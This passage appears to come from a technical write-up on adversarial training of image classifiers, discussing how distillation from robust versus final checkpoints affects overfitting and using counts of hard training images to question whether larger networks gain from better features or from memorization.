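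The experiments with real images fit the theory reasonably well. Training a network on the predictions of an earlier network of the same kind reduced overfitting when the predictions came from the earlier network's most robust checkpoint, but made it worse when they came from its last checkpoint. Both sets of predictions were somewhat soft, but by its last checkpoint a network has memorized much of the training set and makes confident predictions on it. More generally, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports that a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images is a strong indicator of how robust the student becomes, while the teacher's own robustness is a poor one.

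Leaving some training images unfitted can go with better performance on others, as one teacher's effect on ResNet-18 shows. With ordinary PGD training, all ten networks misclassified the same 8,360 training images and all ten correctly classified another 25,927. With targets from this teacher, the first number rose by about 2,100 to 10,464, and the second by about 8,100 to 34,007.

The claim about network size is less secure, because all these counts concern training images. A larger network might classify more of them correctly because it learns better features, or because it has already memorized more of them by its most robust checkpoint. Lee and colleagues found that a WRN-28-10 that hadn't trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified almost none of them correctly under attack. Yet in the 2026 study, all ten WRN-28-10 networks with PGD training failed on only 2,816 training images.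 If the two training recipes are comparable, at least 2,100 of those 5,000 images must have been classified correctly by one or more of the ten, most likely because of memorization. Counting unlearnable images in a held-out set would show how much of the advantage of large networks comes from better features.
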